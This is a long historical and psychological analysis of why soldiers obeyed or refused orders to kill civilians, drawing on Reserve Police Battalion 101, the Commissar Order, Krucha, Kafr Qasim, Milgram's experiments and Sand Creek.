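Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations for his 1996 book *Hitler's Willing Executioners*. He and Browning agreed that Trapp's men had a real choice about whether to kill and that the great majority did not opt out, which Browning (2013) repeated in a review. They disagreed about how much to believe of what the men told prosecutors and about why the men killed.

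Goldhagen disregarded any statement in which a man cleared himself unless other evidence supported it. Suspects in a murder investigation had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant and sickened, and Goldhagen thought Browning had trusted such claims too readily. He gave more weight to statements that embarrassed the battalion. One member testified that there had always been enough volunteers for the firing squads, including at Józefów, and that some volunteers had to stay behind. Another described photographs on the barracks wall that the men could order copies of. Goldhagen also doubted that disgust implied moral objection. A policeman who asked to stop because a point-blank shot had covered him in blood might not have objected to the killing itself.

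Browning wrote in his preface that he had dismissed much of the testimony, partly or wholly, in favour of conflicting accounts. His main reply to Goldhagen was that a historian who followed Goldhagen's rule, and discarded every uncorroborated claim of reluctance or evasion, would find willing killers whatever the men had felt or done. Reluctance is mostly private, and successful evasion by definition has no witnesses.

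Goldhagen's rule would still count the dozen men who stepped forward, because several witnesses described the scene, and those whose sergeants confirmed releasing them. It would exclude most of the men who said they had hidden, dawdled or missed on purpose. Kastenbaum might still count, because he confessed to three killings in the same statement. Browning is right that the rule leans towards one answer, but Goldhagen's suspicion is also reasonable, because by the 1960s a former policeman had much to gain by saying he had stayed near the trucks. It is therefore sensible to treat 20%, the top of Browning's range, as a ceiling. On either historian's reading, at least four in five of the men whose duty was to shoot did so.

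Goldhagen argued that German culture had long carried an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that the policemen killed because they thought it right. He treated them as a representative sample of ordinary Germans, like the respondents in an opinion poll, and concluded that most Germans would have done the same. Browning put more weight on conformity and deference to authority. Frydel writes in *Ordinary Men?* that critics of Browning have mainly objected that he plays down ideology, and that later studies have tried to combine the two positions. Westermann notes that many scholars rejected Goldhagen's account because it reduced everything to one cause.

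The interrogations cannot settle how antisemitic the policemen were, because the prosecutors hardly asked about it and the policemen did not bring it up. Comparing the policemen to an opinion poll sample also has problems. A quarter of them were Party members, which Browning thought was a high share for men of their class. He suspected, without documents to prove it, that the police had favoured members when drafting reservists. Even if the men had been a perfect cross-section of Germans, their conduct could not show how many would have refused a commander who excused nobody, because their own commander wept and excused anyone who asked.

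### The order to shoot Soviet commissars

The Commissar Order, issued on 6 June 1941, required German troops to shoot captured political officers of the Red Army, who were prisoners, not civilians. Front-line units reported these shootings to their superiors at the time, so historians do not have to rely on what suspects said twenty years later. The historian Felix Römer searched the surviving files of the German formations on the Eastern Front for his book *Der Kommissarbefehl* (2008). He found evidence of shootings in more than 80% of the divisions, or roughly 90% if weaker indications are included.

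Römer's figure is the share of divisions that carried out the Commissar Order at least once, so it does not mean that 80 or 90% of German soldiers obeyed. A division that shot one commissar counts the same as one that shot fifty, and most of the thousands of men in either may never have seen a commissar. The remaining divisions did not necessarily refuse. Some of their files are lost, and some units may have captured no commissars or passed them on for others to kill.

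After the war many German officers claimed that their units had ignored the order and reported invented shootings to satisfy headquarters. Some probably did, but so many units reported shootings that invention can explain only a few of the reports. Similar claims survive about generals. *Indifference and Evil*, a student essay by Marcus, repeats the story that Field Marshal Fedor von Bock told his subordinates not to enforce the order because it violated international law and hurt discipline. Bock commanded Army Group Centre in the invasion, and Römer found shootings in all the army groups, so if Bock gave such an instruction, many of his units did not follow it.

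Römer's study comes closest to measuring whether units complied, but it cannot show how often units did not carry out a particular order, because nobody knows how many commissars each unit caught. For that, a historian needs a case in which several units received the same order. One of the few is Major Commichau's battalion in Belarus, where three company commanders did. Josef Sibille refused, another obeyed at once, and the third asked for the order in writing and obeyed when it came. One refusal in three is a striking proportion, but the sample is far too small to apply to an army.

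Soldiers and guards could also ignore an order not to kill. On a death march from the camp at Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. According to Goldhagen, the guards then killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march.

### Rescuers among 18 million

The smallest figure in this literature comes from the German military historian Wolfram Wette, who collected cases of men in uniform who helped Jews and other victims survive. He could name about a hundred among the some 18 million people who served in the Wehrmacht, or about one in 180,000.

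The hundred are rescuers, such as Anton Schmid in Vilnius, who did far more than decline to shoot. They intervened, often in secret and at the risk of execution. The count includes only rescues that became known, which usually required someone to survive and describe them, and many of the people soldiers tried to help were later killed. The total of 18 million includes clerks in Berlin, sailors and men who spent the war in Norway, most of whom never received an order to kill civilians or had a chance to hide a Jew. The figure shows how rare proven rescue was, but it is almost no guide to how a soldier would respond to a direct order.

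Unclear motives also make it hard to decide who counts as a rescuer. Marcus cites men of the 727th Infantry Regiment who issued false work permits to Jews to help them escape arrest, but he admits that the men may have wanted to protect their workforce. The surviving evidence may not show what they intended.

The figures for Battalion 101, the commissars and the rescuers can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. Browning estimated the proportion of men who avoided shooting after their commander had given them a way out. Römer's figure is the percentage of divisions that complied with the order to kill captured commissars. Wette compared the number of people who saved lives with the total number in uniform. Only Browning's estimate comes close to a refusal rate for individual men, and the conditions were unusually favourable to refusing.

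### What soldiers say they would do

Evidence of what soldiers said is easier to collect than evidence of what they did. During the war the British and Americans secretly recorded German prisoners, who were not defending themselves in court. Only 0.2% of the conversations published in Sönke Neitzel and Harald Welzer's *Soldaten* touched on the murder of the Jews. Browning noted in his 2013 review that listeners rarely showed surprise or objected. Some prisoners criticised the methods but not the policy, and only the mass death of Soviet prisoners of war seemed to cause much outrage. The recordings over-represent sailors, airmen and veterans of North Africa, so they are a poor guide to the men who had served where most of the killing took place. But they suggest that open moral objection was uncommon even in private.

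American troops today describe a very different attitude. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members between 13 and 30 June 2025, several months before the six members of Congress published their video. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso reported that about four in five understood they had a duty to disobey an illegal order. Another 9% said they would obey any order, 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment.

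The researchers also asked the troops to describe in their own words what would make an order obviously unlawful. About a quarter wrote in general terms of orders that were plainly wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. The most common specific example, which 26% gave, was an order to harm civilians, the kind of order the law treats as manifestly unlawful.

The four in five American troops in the survey can't fairly be compared with the dozen men who stepped forward at Józefów. The Americans serve in a different army in a different century, and they have been trained in the law of war. They were also answering an easier question, because the order was already labelled illegal. Trapp's men heard that their orders came from the highest authorities, that bombs were falling on German women and children and, by some accounts, that the Jews of the village supported the partisans. The survey is good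 evidence that most of these troops know the rule, but it can't show how many would follow it when an officer they trust gives a reason for the killing and the rest of the platoon is already going along.

### Refusals in current wars

The evidence from recent wars consists of individual accounts. In January 2025 the Associated Press interviewed seven Israeli soldiers who had refused to go on fighting in Gaza. Several said they had been ordered to burn or demolish houses that posed no threat. Yotam Vilk, an officer in the armoured corps, said the instructions were to shoot any unauthorised person who entered an Israeli-controlled buffer zone. He said he had seen at least twelve people killed, including an unarmed teenager he could not forget. About 200 soldiers had by then signed a letter saying they would stop fighting if the government did not secure a ceasefire. The army told the agency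 that it condemned refusal to serve and examined each case individually.

Most of these men refused further service, not an order to kill a particular person. Some objected to what they had seen or done, and others to the government's failure to bring the hostages home. Soldiers could sign the letter for either reason, so its 200 signatures measure opposition to continuing the war, not how many soldiers in Gaza received an unlawful order to shoot or how many of those refused it.

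Some of the testimony from the war in Ukraine comes from Russian deserters. The United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported in March 2025 that former soldiers had described orders to kill surrendering Ukrainian troops rather than take them prisoner. These accounts concern prisoners rather than civilians, and they are better evidence that commanders gave such orders than of how often soldiers refused them. Soldiers who stayed in the ranks and deliberately missed have good reason to keep silent while the war continues. Most of the German refusers told their stories ten years or more after Germany's surrender, when prosecutors questioned them.

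## Why most obeyed and what made refusal more likely

In two cases, one German and one Israeli, several officers under the same battalion commander received the same order to kill civilians on the same day. Some carried it out and others did not, and because their orders and circumstances were so similar, the cases help to explain the difference.

### Three companies in Belarus

In the autumn of 1941 the 1st Battalion of the 691st Infantry Regiment guarded the area around the town of Krugloye, behind the German front. On about 7 October its commander, Major Alfred Commichau, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. Prescott, Beorn and colleagues reconstruct what followed in a case study for American officer cadets, based largely on postwar court records.

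Two weeks earlier, the general in charge of the rear area had held a conference at Mogilev on fighting partisans. The commander of an Einsatzgruppe lectured there on the "Jewish Question". The participants also watched troops search a village. The troops could not identify any partisans, so they shot 13 Jewish men and 19 Jewish women. The regiment's adjutant later suspected that this training had led to Commichau's order.

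Lieutenant Hermann Kuhls, a 33-year-old member of both the Nazi Party and the SS, began shooting Jews at once. Josef Sibille told Commichau that his company would shoot no Jews unless it caught them with partisans. He suffered nothing worse for his refusal than a reputation for softness. Captain Friedrich Nöll, who had received the order by messenger, asked for written confirmation, hoping it would never come. It arrived two or three days later, signed by Commichau. Nöll asked for volunteers, and when nobody came forward, he gave the task to his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, and withdrew to his office.

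Zimber read the order to a platoon that had just returned from a night operation. The men were indignant. "Orders are orders," he told them. He assigned some to round up the Jews of the village of Krucha, some to guard them in a small square, and some to shoot them in a wood about 200 metres away, with two soldiers firing at each victim. They and the local police killed 114 people.

A few of the men got out of the shooting. Sergeant Leopold W. heard about it in advance and asked Zimber to leave him out, saying there were enough people who would do it voluntarily. Zimber excused him. On the way to the wood, Private Wilhelm Magel and a sergeant with a doctorate in theology discussed how to avoid taking part. When they got there, the sergeant asked Zimber to relieve them, and Zimber agreed, but only once the next pair arrived. Magel said he closed his eyes and fired without aiming. The victim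 was still standing, so Zimber told a local policeman to do the killing, and the two men went back to guard the square.

Kuhls's convictions help explain why he obeyed so quickly, although Sibille belonged to the Party too. Nöll's obedience is more puzzling because he and Sibille were both teachers in their forties and veterans of the First World War. The Darmstadt court that convicted Nöll in 1956 found that he had recognised the order as criminal. By his own account, he had known since the earlier war that a soldier could refuse a criminal order. The judges thought he had obeyed because he feared getting into trouble, seeming weak and looking like a political opponent. They sentenced him to three years in prison and Zimber to two.

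The clearest difference between the two men is that Sibille refused Commichau directly, while Nöll never told him that he objected. The account of Sibille's refusal comes from his own letter to the prosecutor, written after Commichau was dead, but the judges believed him and used his evidence in convicting Nöll.

### The curfew at Kafr Qasim

Kafr Qasim is an Arab village in Israel, which in 1956 lay a few hundred metres from the Jordanian border. Its people were Israeli citizens but lived under military government, with a nightly curfew. On 29 October, the day Israel attacked Egypt, Colonel Issachar Shadmi brought the curfew in the border villages forward to five in the afternoon. He decided this at one o'clock, when many villagers were already in their fields, according to The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago*. The village's mayor was warned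 at half past four, according to the online encyclopedia Palquest.

Major Shmuel Malinki, whose Border Police battalion had to enforce the curfew, testified that he had asked Shadmi what to do about a civilian who came home without knowing of the change. Bilsky, in *Kufr Qassem*, quotes the reply as "I don't want any sentiment, I don't want any arrests", followed by an Arabic blessing for the dead. Shadmi claimed that Malinki had distorted his orders, and a commission of inquiry believed him. A later study of the trial, *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013), treats Shadmi's version as an excuse made up afterwards. Malinki told his officers to shoot anyone who came home after five. When somebody asked about women and children, he answered that the curfew applied to everyone.

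Eight officers received this order, and only Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan carried it out, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre*. That may not be quite right, since the journalist Uri Avnery, in *Publishing the story of the massacre at Kafr Qasim*, remembered some casualties in one other village. At the entrance to Kafr Qasim, Dahan's men stopped people coming home by bicycle, truck, bus and cart, and shot them. Within about an hour they killed between 47 and 50 people, depending on the count.

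At nearby Kafr Bara, Lieutenant Nimrod Lampert, aged 22, told his men to spare the latecomers. His company commander, Haim Levy, remarked that nobody had been killed there, unlike in other places. Lampert asked whether they should take people out of their homes and shoot them. At Jaljulya, Binyamin Kol fired into the air and shouted at the returning workers in Arabic to go home fast. At the checkpoint Kol, a Jewish refugee from Germany, remembered a policeman telling him to run home fast during the pogrom of November 1938.

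*Message of massacre lives on for Palestinians* (Cook, 2008) summarises interviews about these events that both men gave to the newspaper Haaretz 52 years later. Kol had also testified at the trial. Lampert's conduct counts as refusal because he defended his decision to his superior's face. Kol seems to have simply disobeyed, which is closer to evasion.

Levy was also the company commander responsible for Kafr Qasim, so Lampert and Dahan had the same superiors all the way up, but they understood the order differently. Lampert took it as an instruction to murder people in cold blood. Levy told the court, "Today I find this unreasonable. At the time, I thought it was reasonable." *Transcripts of Kafr Qasem massacre trial revealed* (Aderet, 2022) quotes this testimony from transcripts that Israel kept secret until 2022. Dahan had spent most of his time fighting infiltrators, Palestinians who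 crossed the border without permission. He wrote in a note for his lawyer that he hated Arabs because they were enemies, and that he had had no problems with them in Morocco, where he came from.

A military court tried eleven men and in October 1958 convicted eight, including Malinki and Dahan. Judge Benjamin Halevi ruled that a soldier must disobey an order that is obviously illegal. The illegality must "wave like a black flag over the given order" and be plain to anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not corrupt. If only lawyers can detect the illegality, the duty to obey still applies.

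Levy's testimony shows a difficulty with this test, because an officer may see nothing wrong with such an order. The best answer is the conduct of the other officers. Lampert and Kol understood well enough what the order meant, with no legal advice and only a few hours. According to the encyclopedia article *Kafr Qasim massacre*, the court cited the restraint of other commanders against Dahan's claim that he had had no choice.

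The Israeli research institute Akevot reports that an appeal court cut the sentences to 14 years for Malinki, ten for Dahan and a squad commander, and three for the rest. The state soon pardoned them all. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of murder and fined him ten Israeli cents for changing the curfew without written authority.

### Milgram's experiments

Historians usually have only the testimony of the men involved to explain why soldiers obeyed. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, studied obedience under controlled conditions in the early 1960s and collected the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). He recruited men from around New Haven for what he called a study of memory. Each volunteer played a teacher who read out word pairs to a learner, who secretly worked for Milgram. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, marked from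 15 to 450 volts, on a shock generator. The teacher did not know that the shocks were fake.

In the standard version, the learner sat in another room. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, from "please continue" to telling him that he had no other choice. Of the 40 teachers, 26 continued to 450 volts.

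Milgram then varied the set-up. In one version the volunteer sat beside two other teachers, who were working for Milgram. One of them refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the end. In another version the volunteer helped with the word test while somebody else pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The same kind of man, under the same authority, was therefore much more or less likely to continue depending on what the people beside him did and who pressed the switches.

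Milgram argued that people in a hierarchy enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible for what they do. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the volunteers kept going because they believed in the study's scientific purpose and identified with the experimenter, though they also felt for the learner. On this view, which they call engaged followership, whether volunteers obey depends on whether they feel closer to the experimenter or the learner.

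The best evidence for their reading is how volunteers responded to a plain command. Only the last of the four phrases was unmistakably an order, and when the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated a shortened version of the experiment in the 2000s, nobody who heard that phrase continued. Haslam and Reicher, working with Megan Birney, also gave people the unpleasant task of choosing insulting words for increasingly likeable groups. Their volunteers persisted longer when told that the experiment required it than when told that they had no choice. That task is very mild compared with hurting someone, and Burger's volunteers heard the fourth phrase only after balking three times. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply follow orders.

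Andre Modigliani and François Rochat (1995) analysed recordings of Milgram's sessions in Bridgeport, Connecticut, and found that the earlier a volunteer began to object, the more likely he was to eventually refuse. Each shock he gave without protest made it more awkward to say that the next one was wrong. The finding is a correlation, though, and the men who protested early may simply have disliked the task more from the start.

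The experiments are a limited guide to a massacre. The experimenter assured the volunteers that the shocks would do no permanent damage, and they thought the learner had agreed to take part, whereas soldiers ordered to shoot civilians know that the people in front of them are about to die. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that the experimenter often went beyond his script and that some volunteers doubted the shocks were real. A volunteer also met the experimenter only once, for about an hour, while a soldier had to live with his officers and comrades for months or years. The 65% of volunteers who went to the end in New Haven is not an estimate of how many soldiers would shoot. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful because they suggest what to look for in the historical cases.

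### Loyalty to comrades

The historian Thomas Kühne, whose work Westermann summarises, argues that German soldiers who would not join in an atrocity risked "social death", exclusion from the group they depended on. Browning reached a similar conclusion about Reserve Police Battalion 101. A man who stepped out at Józefów was leaving an unpleasant job to his comrades, and most who did so said they were too weak for it, which avoided suggesting that the others were doing wrong. Leopold W. also avoided suggesting this when he remarked at Krucha that there were others who would do it voluntarily.

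The Israeli officers felt this pressure after the event. Lampert said that fellow officers were furious with him during the trial for not doing what they had done, and that he received threatening telephone calls for two years. Kol testified that when he heard about the rising death toll at Kafr Qasim, he envied Dahan. Kol had spared people and still felt that he had failed at his job. Haslam and Reicher's account explains this feeling better than Milgram's agentic state, which does not explain it, because a man can disobey an order and still identify with those who gave it.

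Loyalty could lead men to carry out a massacre that most of them disliked. At Krucha nobody volunteered, the platoon protested, and one soldier recalled that hardly anyone spoke about the shooting that evening. But once Zimber had assigned the tasks, each man saw the others going to their places. The version of Milgram's experiment with two rebels suggests that a couple of open refusals at that moment might have made a large difference. They would not necessarily have saved anyone, because an officer can order another man to shoot, whereas the shocks in the laboratory stopped when the volunteer did. At the ditch at My Lai, three men refused to fire, but others fired.

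### Belief that refusal was fatal

Defendants in German courts most often said they had obeyed because they feared punishment, but this explanation fits the conduct of the men at Krucha badly. Zimber excused Leopold W. from the shooting as soon as he asked, and agreed to release Magel and the theologian too, though only after they had taken one turn at it. The Darmstadt judges found that nobody had threatened Nöll or Zimber. They noted that Nöll had been given no deadline for carrying out the order, and that he knew Commichau well enough to raise the matter without angering him.

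Men feared lesser consequences than death, such as a bad report, a stalled career or a reputation for weakness. These fears had some basis. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's teaching guide *A Wehrmacht Battalion and Its Orders, Fall 1941* notes that Germans who refused risked exclusion by their peers and sometimes professional disadvantage. Fear of death can explain why Erdemović shot at Branjevo, where the other soldiers threatened to kill him. Fear of embarrassment is a much weaker excuse, but it is the better-supported explanation for most of the German cases.

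### Ideology

Strong belief made some men quick to obey, such as Kuhls, whose own soldiers considered him radical. It also gave more reluctant men a way to justify obeying. According to HistoryNet, Zimber argued that Jews supported the partisans and were therefore a legitimate target. The company clerk testified that most of the men obeyed unwillingly and thought this reasoning poor, but that some found the order brutal and necessary because of the partisans. Another soldier remembered that the men had scorned the shooting, since the victims had not fought and were being killed only because of their race.

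In Israel the idea of the infiltrator had a similar effect. Bilsky uses the judgment to show how this idea blurred the line between citizen and enemy. When the prosecution asked Malinki about the murdered women, he replied by asking who could guarantee that a woman with a large belly was pregnant and not carrying something. One witness complained that nobody had told the men whether the people coming home were "citizens or Arabs". Halevi responded in his judgment by replacing the word "Arabs" with "citizens" and listing the names of the dead after each group of killings.

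Ideology alone cannot explain why Lampert and Dahan behaved so differently, since both served in the same force in the same border war. Beorn, the historian who did much of the research on the 691st Regiment, concluded that "institutional and unit cultures were decisive" for whether German soldiers took part. His view fits both cases, because in each, a single officer's interpretation of the order determined what dozens of men did.

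### Gradual involvement and divided tasks

Milgram's generator went up in steps of 15 volts, so no single step seemed much worse than the one before. Atrocities can escalate in the same way. German soldiers in the Soviet Union had forced Jews into ghettos and labour before being asked to shoot whole communities. But Nöll's men had seen nothing like the shooting at Krucha, and Dahan's platoon went from a briefing to a massacre in a few hours. Gradual involvement therefore explains a first massacre less well than later ones, when refusing would mean admitting that the earlier killing was wrong. It also helps explain why the men who dropped out at Józefów mostly did so before the shooting or soon after it began.

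Dividing the work made it easier for everyone to take part. At Krucha the men who rounded people up did not shoot them. The shooters fired in pairs, so neither man could be sure that his bullet had killed. Zimber finished off the wounded with help from local policemen. Responsibility was also divided along the chain of command. Commichau gave the order, Nöll passed it on, and Zimber organised the shooting without having decided on it. The men guarding the square were in much the same position as the 37 volunteers in Milgram's experiment who stayed to the end while someone else pressed the switches.

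Division of labour lowers refusal because fewer men ever have to decide whether to kill. In Browning's study of Battalion 101, auxiliaries recruited in the occupied Soviet Union did most of the shooting at Łomazy, a month after Józefów, and the German policemen found the day much less upsetting.

### How the commander framed the order

At Józefów, Major Trapp offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to the killing, and about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward to be excused. At Krucha, Nöll asked for volunteers to kill, and nobody stepped forward. The contrast suggests that many soldiers would do whatever kept them from standing out. It is only suggestive, since other German units had no trouble finding volunteers, and Nöll's men killed once he ordered them to.

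The reasons commanders gave mattered too. Commichau told Sibille that there would be no peace from the partisans until the Jews were gone. Levy testified that his commander had called a number of fatalities "desirable", and some of the border policemen understood that a few deaths in each village would keep the other villagers quiet or frighten them into leaving for Jordan. These explanations presented killing as a means to something the men already wanted. On Haslam and Reicher's account, this is more persuasive than a bare command. A commander's refusal had just as much effect. Sibille's company shot nobody under Commichau's order, and Lampert's men held their fire because he told them to.

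### What helped men refuse

Deciding early helped. At Krucha, Leopold W. asked to be excused before the platoon set out and never went to the wood, whereas Magel and the theologian waited until they were there and had to take a turn shooting. Entrich and Riebstein, the two police officers at Lutsk, had decided months beforehand to reject an order to kill. Time alone was not enough, as Nöll had two or three days and spent them hoping he would not have to choose.

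Knowing that someone else agreed also made refusal easier. Magel had the theologian, who made the request for both of them, and Entrich had the support of his immediate superior. The Darmstadt judges thought that a firm refusal by Zimber might have strengthened Nöll's resolve, and that protests from two company commanders might have made Commichau reconsider. Nobody can check that guess, but it is consistent with Milgram's experiments, in which obedience fell sharply when volunteers saw two others refuse.

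Higher rank gave a soldier more freedom to act. Sibille could argue with a major on the telephone, and Lampert could decide for a whole platoon, but a private could do neither. Rank also made it easier to obey without watching the killing. Nöll handed it to a sergeant, which the judges called "unworthy of an officer".

Knowing procedure helped when it let a soldier demand something that those ordering the killing could not easily provide. The police major at Sumy asked for a court's sentence against people whom no court had tried. Nöll asked only for a written order, which Commichau just had to sign. After that, Nöll had nothing left to ask for, and he had never stated his objection to the order.

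Asking for another job, such as guard duty, also worked at Krucha, where Zimber granted every recorded request. After their one turn in the wood, Magel and the theologian went back to guarding the people in the square, who could hear the shots and were begging the soldiers not to kill them.

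## What the refusals changed

The men who got out of the shooting at Krucha did not save anyone, because the rest of the platoon and the local police did the killing. A refusal can save people on the day, delay the killing, or help to expose it later and bring the killers to trial. When many men are reluctant, the organisers may also change how they kill, which need not help the victims.

### Substitution

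Substitution occurs when someone else carries out the killing that a soldier refused to do. Suppose an officer orders 500 men to shoot 1,500 people, roughly the numbers at Józefów. If every man takes part, each shoots an average of three people. If 60 refuse, the other 440 shoot an average of about 3.4 each, and all 1,500 people still die.

Refusals save people in this example only if time or willing men run out. If each man can shoot at most four people before dark, 375 of the 500 men are enough to kill all 1,500 people, so the first 125 refusals save no one. Each further refusal leaves four more people alive at nightfall, so 150 refusals would leave 100 alive. More generally, if N men have orders to kill V people and each can kill at most c, then r refusals leave V − c(N − r) people alive, or none if that is negative.

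At Józefów the limit was much higher than four. The members of one squad had each killed between ten and twenty people before they asked to stop. At ten each, 150 men could kill 1,500 people in a day, so 350 of the 500 could refuse without saving anyone. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men did not shoot, which was far too few to change the outcome. Even people still alive at nightfall would survive only if something kept the killers from coming back the next morning.

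The calculation assumes that each man decides alone. A refuser who persuades others can have more effect than the calculation implies, as the two rebels did in Milgram's experiment. He still has to persuade enough men to leave the officer with too few shooters.

### When refusing saved lives

Refusing was most likely to save people when nobody else was there to kill them. The SD shot 365 people in Griese's absence without needing his battalion's help, and at the Pilica hall an officer found men from another town to do the killing. But at Kafr Bara, Lieutenant Lampert commanded the only men enforcing the curfew. When he told them to spare the latecomers, no other unit came to shoot them, and once the villagers were home, the order to shoot had no purpose.

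Lampert's case also shows that a commander, unlike a private, can withdraw all the available shooters at once. He was also the person who would otherwise have had to find replacements. Sibille did the same with a whole company in Belarus. But a commander can protect people only within his authority and only while he keeps it. Battel later had to give up the Jews he had sheltered, and Hornig kept only his own platoon out of a shooting that went ahead.

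A refuser or witness can also appeal to someone more senior, but this works only if that person wants the killing to stop and can act in time. Thompson's complaint at My Lai led to an order against unnecessary killing, but by then most of the victims were dead. At Belaya Tserkov, a town in occupied Ukraine, Paul Blobel's SS unit and its Ukrainian auxiliaries had killed the Jewish adults and older children by August 1941, leaving about 90 children under seven. Helmuth Groscurth, an army staff officer, delayed the killing of these children by a day or two and appealed to his superiors, but Field Marshal Walter von Reichenau, commander of the Sixth Army, decided that it should go ahead.

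An objection could itself lead to other men being given the task, as happened next. In a study of how German units developed their methods of mass shooting, Russell quotes the later testimony of Blobel's subordinate August Häfner. Blobel ordered him to have the children shot by Waffen-SS men. Häfner protested that the men were too young, and when Blobel told him to use his own men, he answered that they had small children themselves. After about ten minutes of argument, Häfner suggested the Ukrainian militia. Nobody objected, and the militia shot the children.

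An appeal against a killing had little time to work, and even Himmler's agreement could come too late. On 29 November 1941 a train with 1,000 Jews from Berlin reached Riga, where Friedrich Jeckeln, the senior SS and police commander, decided to have them shot the next morning. Rudolf Lange, a security police officer, opposed this and informed Himmler, who ordered Jeckeln to spare the transport, but Jeckeln's men had already killed everyone on it. Lange did not oppose mass murder in general, and Russell finds Himmler's reason for intervening unclear.

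Army commanders had more success against the Commissar Order. They persuaded Hitler to suspend it in May 1942 by arguing that it made Soviet troops fight harder. By then German units had been shooting commissars for almost a year.

### Sand Creek

In an early and well-recorded case, two officers refused orders to kill civilians at Sand Creek, in what is now Colorado. The massacre went on, but their accounts helped to expose it. In June 1864, during fighting between settlers and several peoples of the Great Plains, the territory's governor, John Evans, told "friendly Indians" to report to Army posts. The stated aim was to keep troops from killing them by mistake, according to History Colorado's *Saving the Soule-Cramer Letters* (2014). That September, Major Edward Wynkoop of Fort Lyon received peace letters from Cheyenne and Arapaho chiefs, and talks near Denver followed. Major Scott Anthony,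 who later commanded the fort, also promised the chiefs safety.

By late November a group of Cheyenne and Arapaho had camped at Sand Creek, about a night's march from the fort. Lieutenant Joseph Cramer, who served at the fort, estimated that they numbered no more than 500, about 350 of them women and children. The National Park Service's *Joseph Cramer Biography* includes the letter he wrote three weeks after the massacre. Three days before the attack, Anthony had allowed three men to go to the village to trade.

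Colonel John Chivington, a Methodist minister turned soldier, reached Fort Lyon on the morning of 28 November. He posted pickets around it and let nobody out, so no one could warn the village or ask a higher headquarters to stop him. Captain Silas Soule, a company commander at the fort, told a room full of officers that any man who knew the circumstances and still took part in the attack was a coward. Chivington and his officers swore to hang him. Soule refused to take his words back and wrote that every officer of the post except Anthony supported him. Cramer told the colonel that the attack would be murder.

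Both men still marched that night with the column, which had about 700 men according to The American Catholic's *November 29 1864 Sand Creek Massacre* (2014). The troops opened fire at daybreak. The interpreter John Smith and a soldier who had been trading in the village came out with white flags, and the troops shot at them too. Soule wrote to Wynkoop, in a letter reprinted in the National Park Service's *The Life of Silas Soule*, that he had refused to fire and had led his company across the creek. He wrote that it was the only company to keep its formation, and that "we did not fire a shot."

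Cramer wrote that he had sworn not to fire and did not. The evidence that all his men held back is weaker. In his letter he describes only himself and Soule as holding back, though his National Park Service biography says his men refused too. The Park Service's *Wayside*, the text of a sign at the site, more cautiously describes both companies as taking "little or no part."

The massacre lasted six to eight hours. Soule estimated that the troops killed about 200 people, around 140 of them women and children, and Cramer's estimate was close to his. Chivington claimed 500 or 600. Soule and Cramer both wrongly listed the Cheyenne chief Black Kettle among the dead, so their letters aren't reliable on every point. Their central claims are better supported, because Smith and the soldier who had come out with a white flag also gave sworn statements.

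Many people escaped, but neither officer claimed that holding his fire had helped them. In the few rescues Soule described, someone intervened. Soule got Charlie Bent, the son of a white trader and a Cheyenne woman, into the fort. Another man saved Smith and a woman during the attack, and Lieutenant James Cannon and some soldiers from Fort Lyon later stopped others from murdering Smith. Cramer took twenty men to protect the Bent family, and the men threatening it backed down. Nobody protected Smith's son Jack, a prisoner, and a soldier murdered him the next day.

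Chivington did not need the two companies that refused. He had hundreds of other men and a battery of artillery, and the people he was attacking were mostly unarmed.

### What the inquiries achieved

Soule wrote to Wynkoop on 14 December, and Cramer did so on the 19th. Both expected Chivington to try to have them dismissed, and Cramer begged Wynkoop to keep him from becoming a general. Cramer was also preparing a report for another general, hoping for an investigation. Copies of both letters circulated among officials, and History Colorado credits the letters with prompting inquiries by the Army and Congress.

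Other people had probably complained as well. On 11 January 1865 Army headquarters in Washington, citing informants it trusted, ordered an investigation. Wynkoop, who had been sent back to Fort Lyon to investigate, did not report until the 15th. He drew on accounts from officers and soldiers and called Chivington an "inhuman monster," according to *Early January, 1865*, a timeline of the aftermath. The investigators did not enter the letters in evidence, probably because Soule and Cramer had written them privately to a friend and not under oath. But both men testified at the inquiries, as did others who had been at Sand Creek.

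Chivington claimed that the villagers had fired first and had raised no white flag, according to the National Park Service's *John Chivington*. Congress's Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War rejected his account and found that he had "deliberately planned a foul and dastardly massacre," as The Spectator reported that August. The committee also called for Governor Evans's removal, and he resigned on 1 August.

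No court tried Chivington. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the Army could not court-martial him or his men because he had already left the service and their enlistments had run out. The Denver Public Library adds that his reputation as a hero of an earlier Civil War battle protected him from criminal prosecution, though Soule's testimony ended his political hopes.

Soule did not live to see the committee's report have any effect. He had become head of the military police in Denver, and on 23 April 1865, about two months after he testified, a gunman shot him dead in the street. He had been married for three weeks. The suspect was Charles Squier, a private in another Colorado regiment. Cannon followed him to New Mexico, and the Army brought him back for trial. Squier escaped from the Denver jail on 5 October, days before his court-martial, and never faced justice, according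 to an archive note reproduced in Detour Through History's *Court Martial of Charles W. Squires* (2020).

Many people in Colorado believed that Soule had been killed for his testimony, as did Wynkoop, but Buckfifty's *Silas Soule, Assassinated* (2009) notes that nobody ever proved a connection. The timing and Chivington's open hostility make revenge plausible, but without a trial it remains a suspicion.

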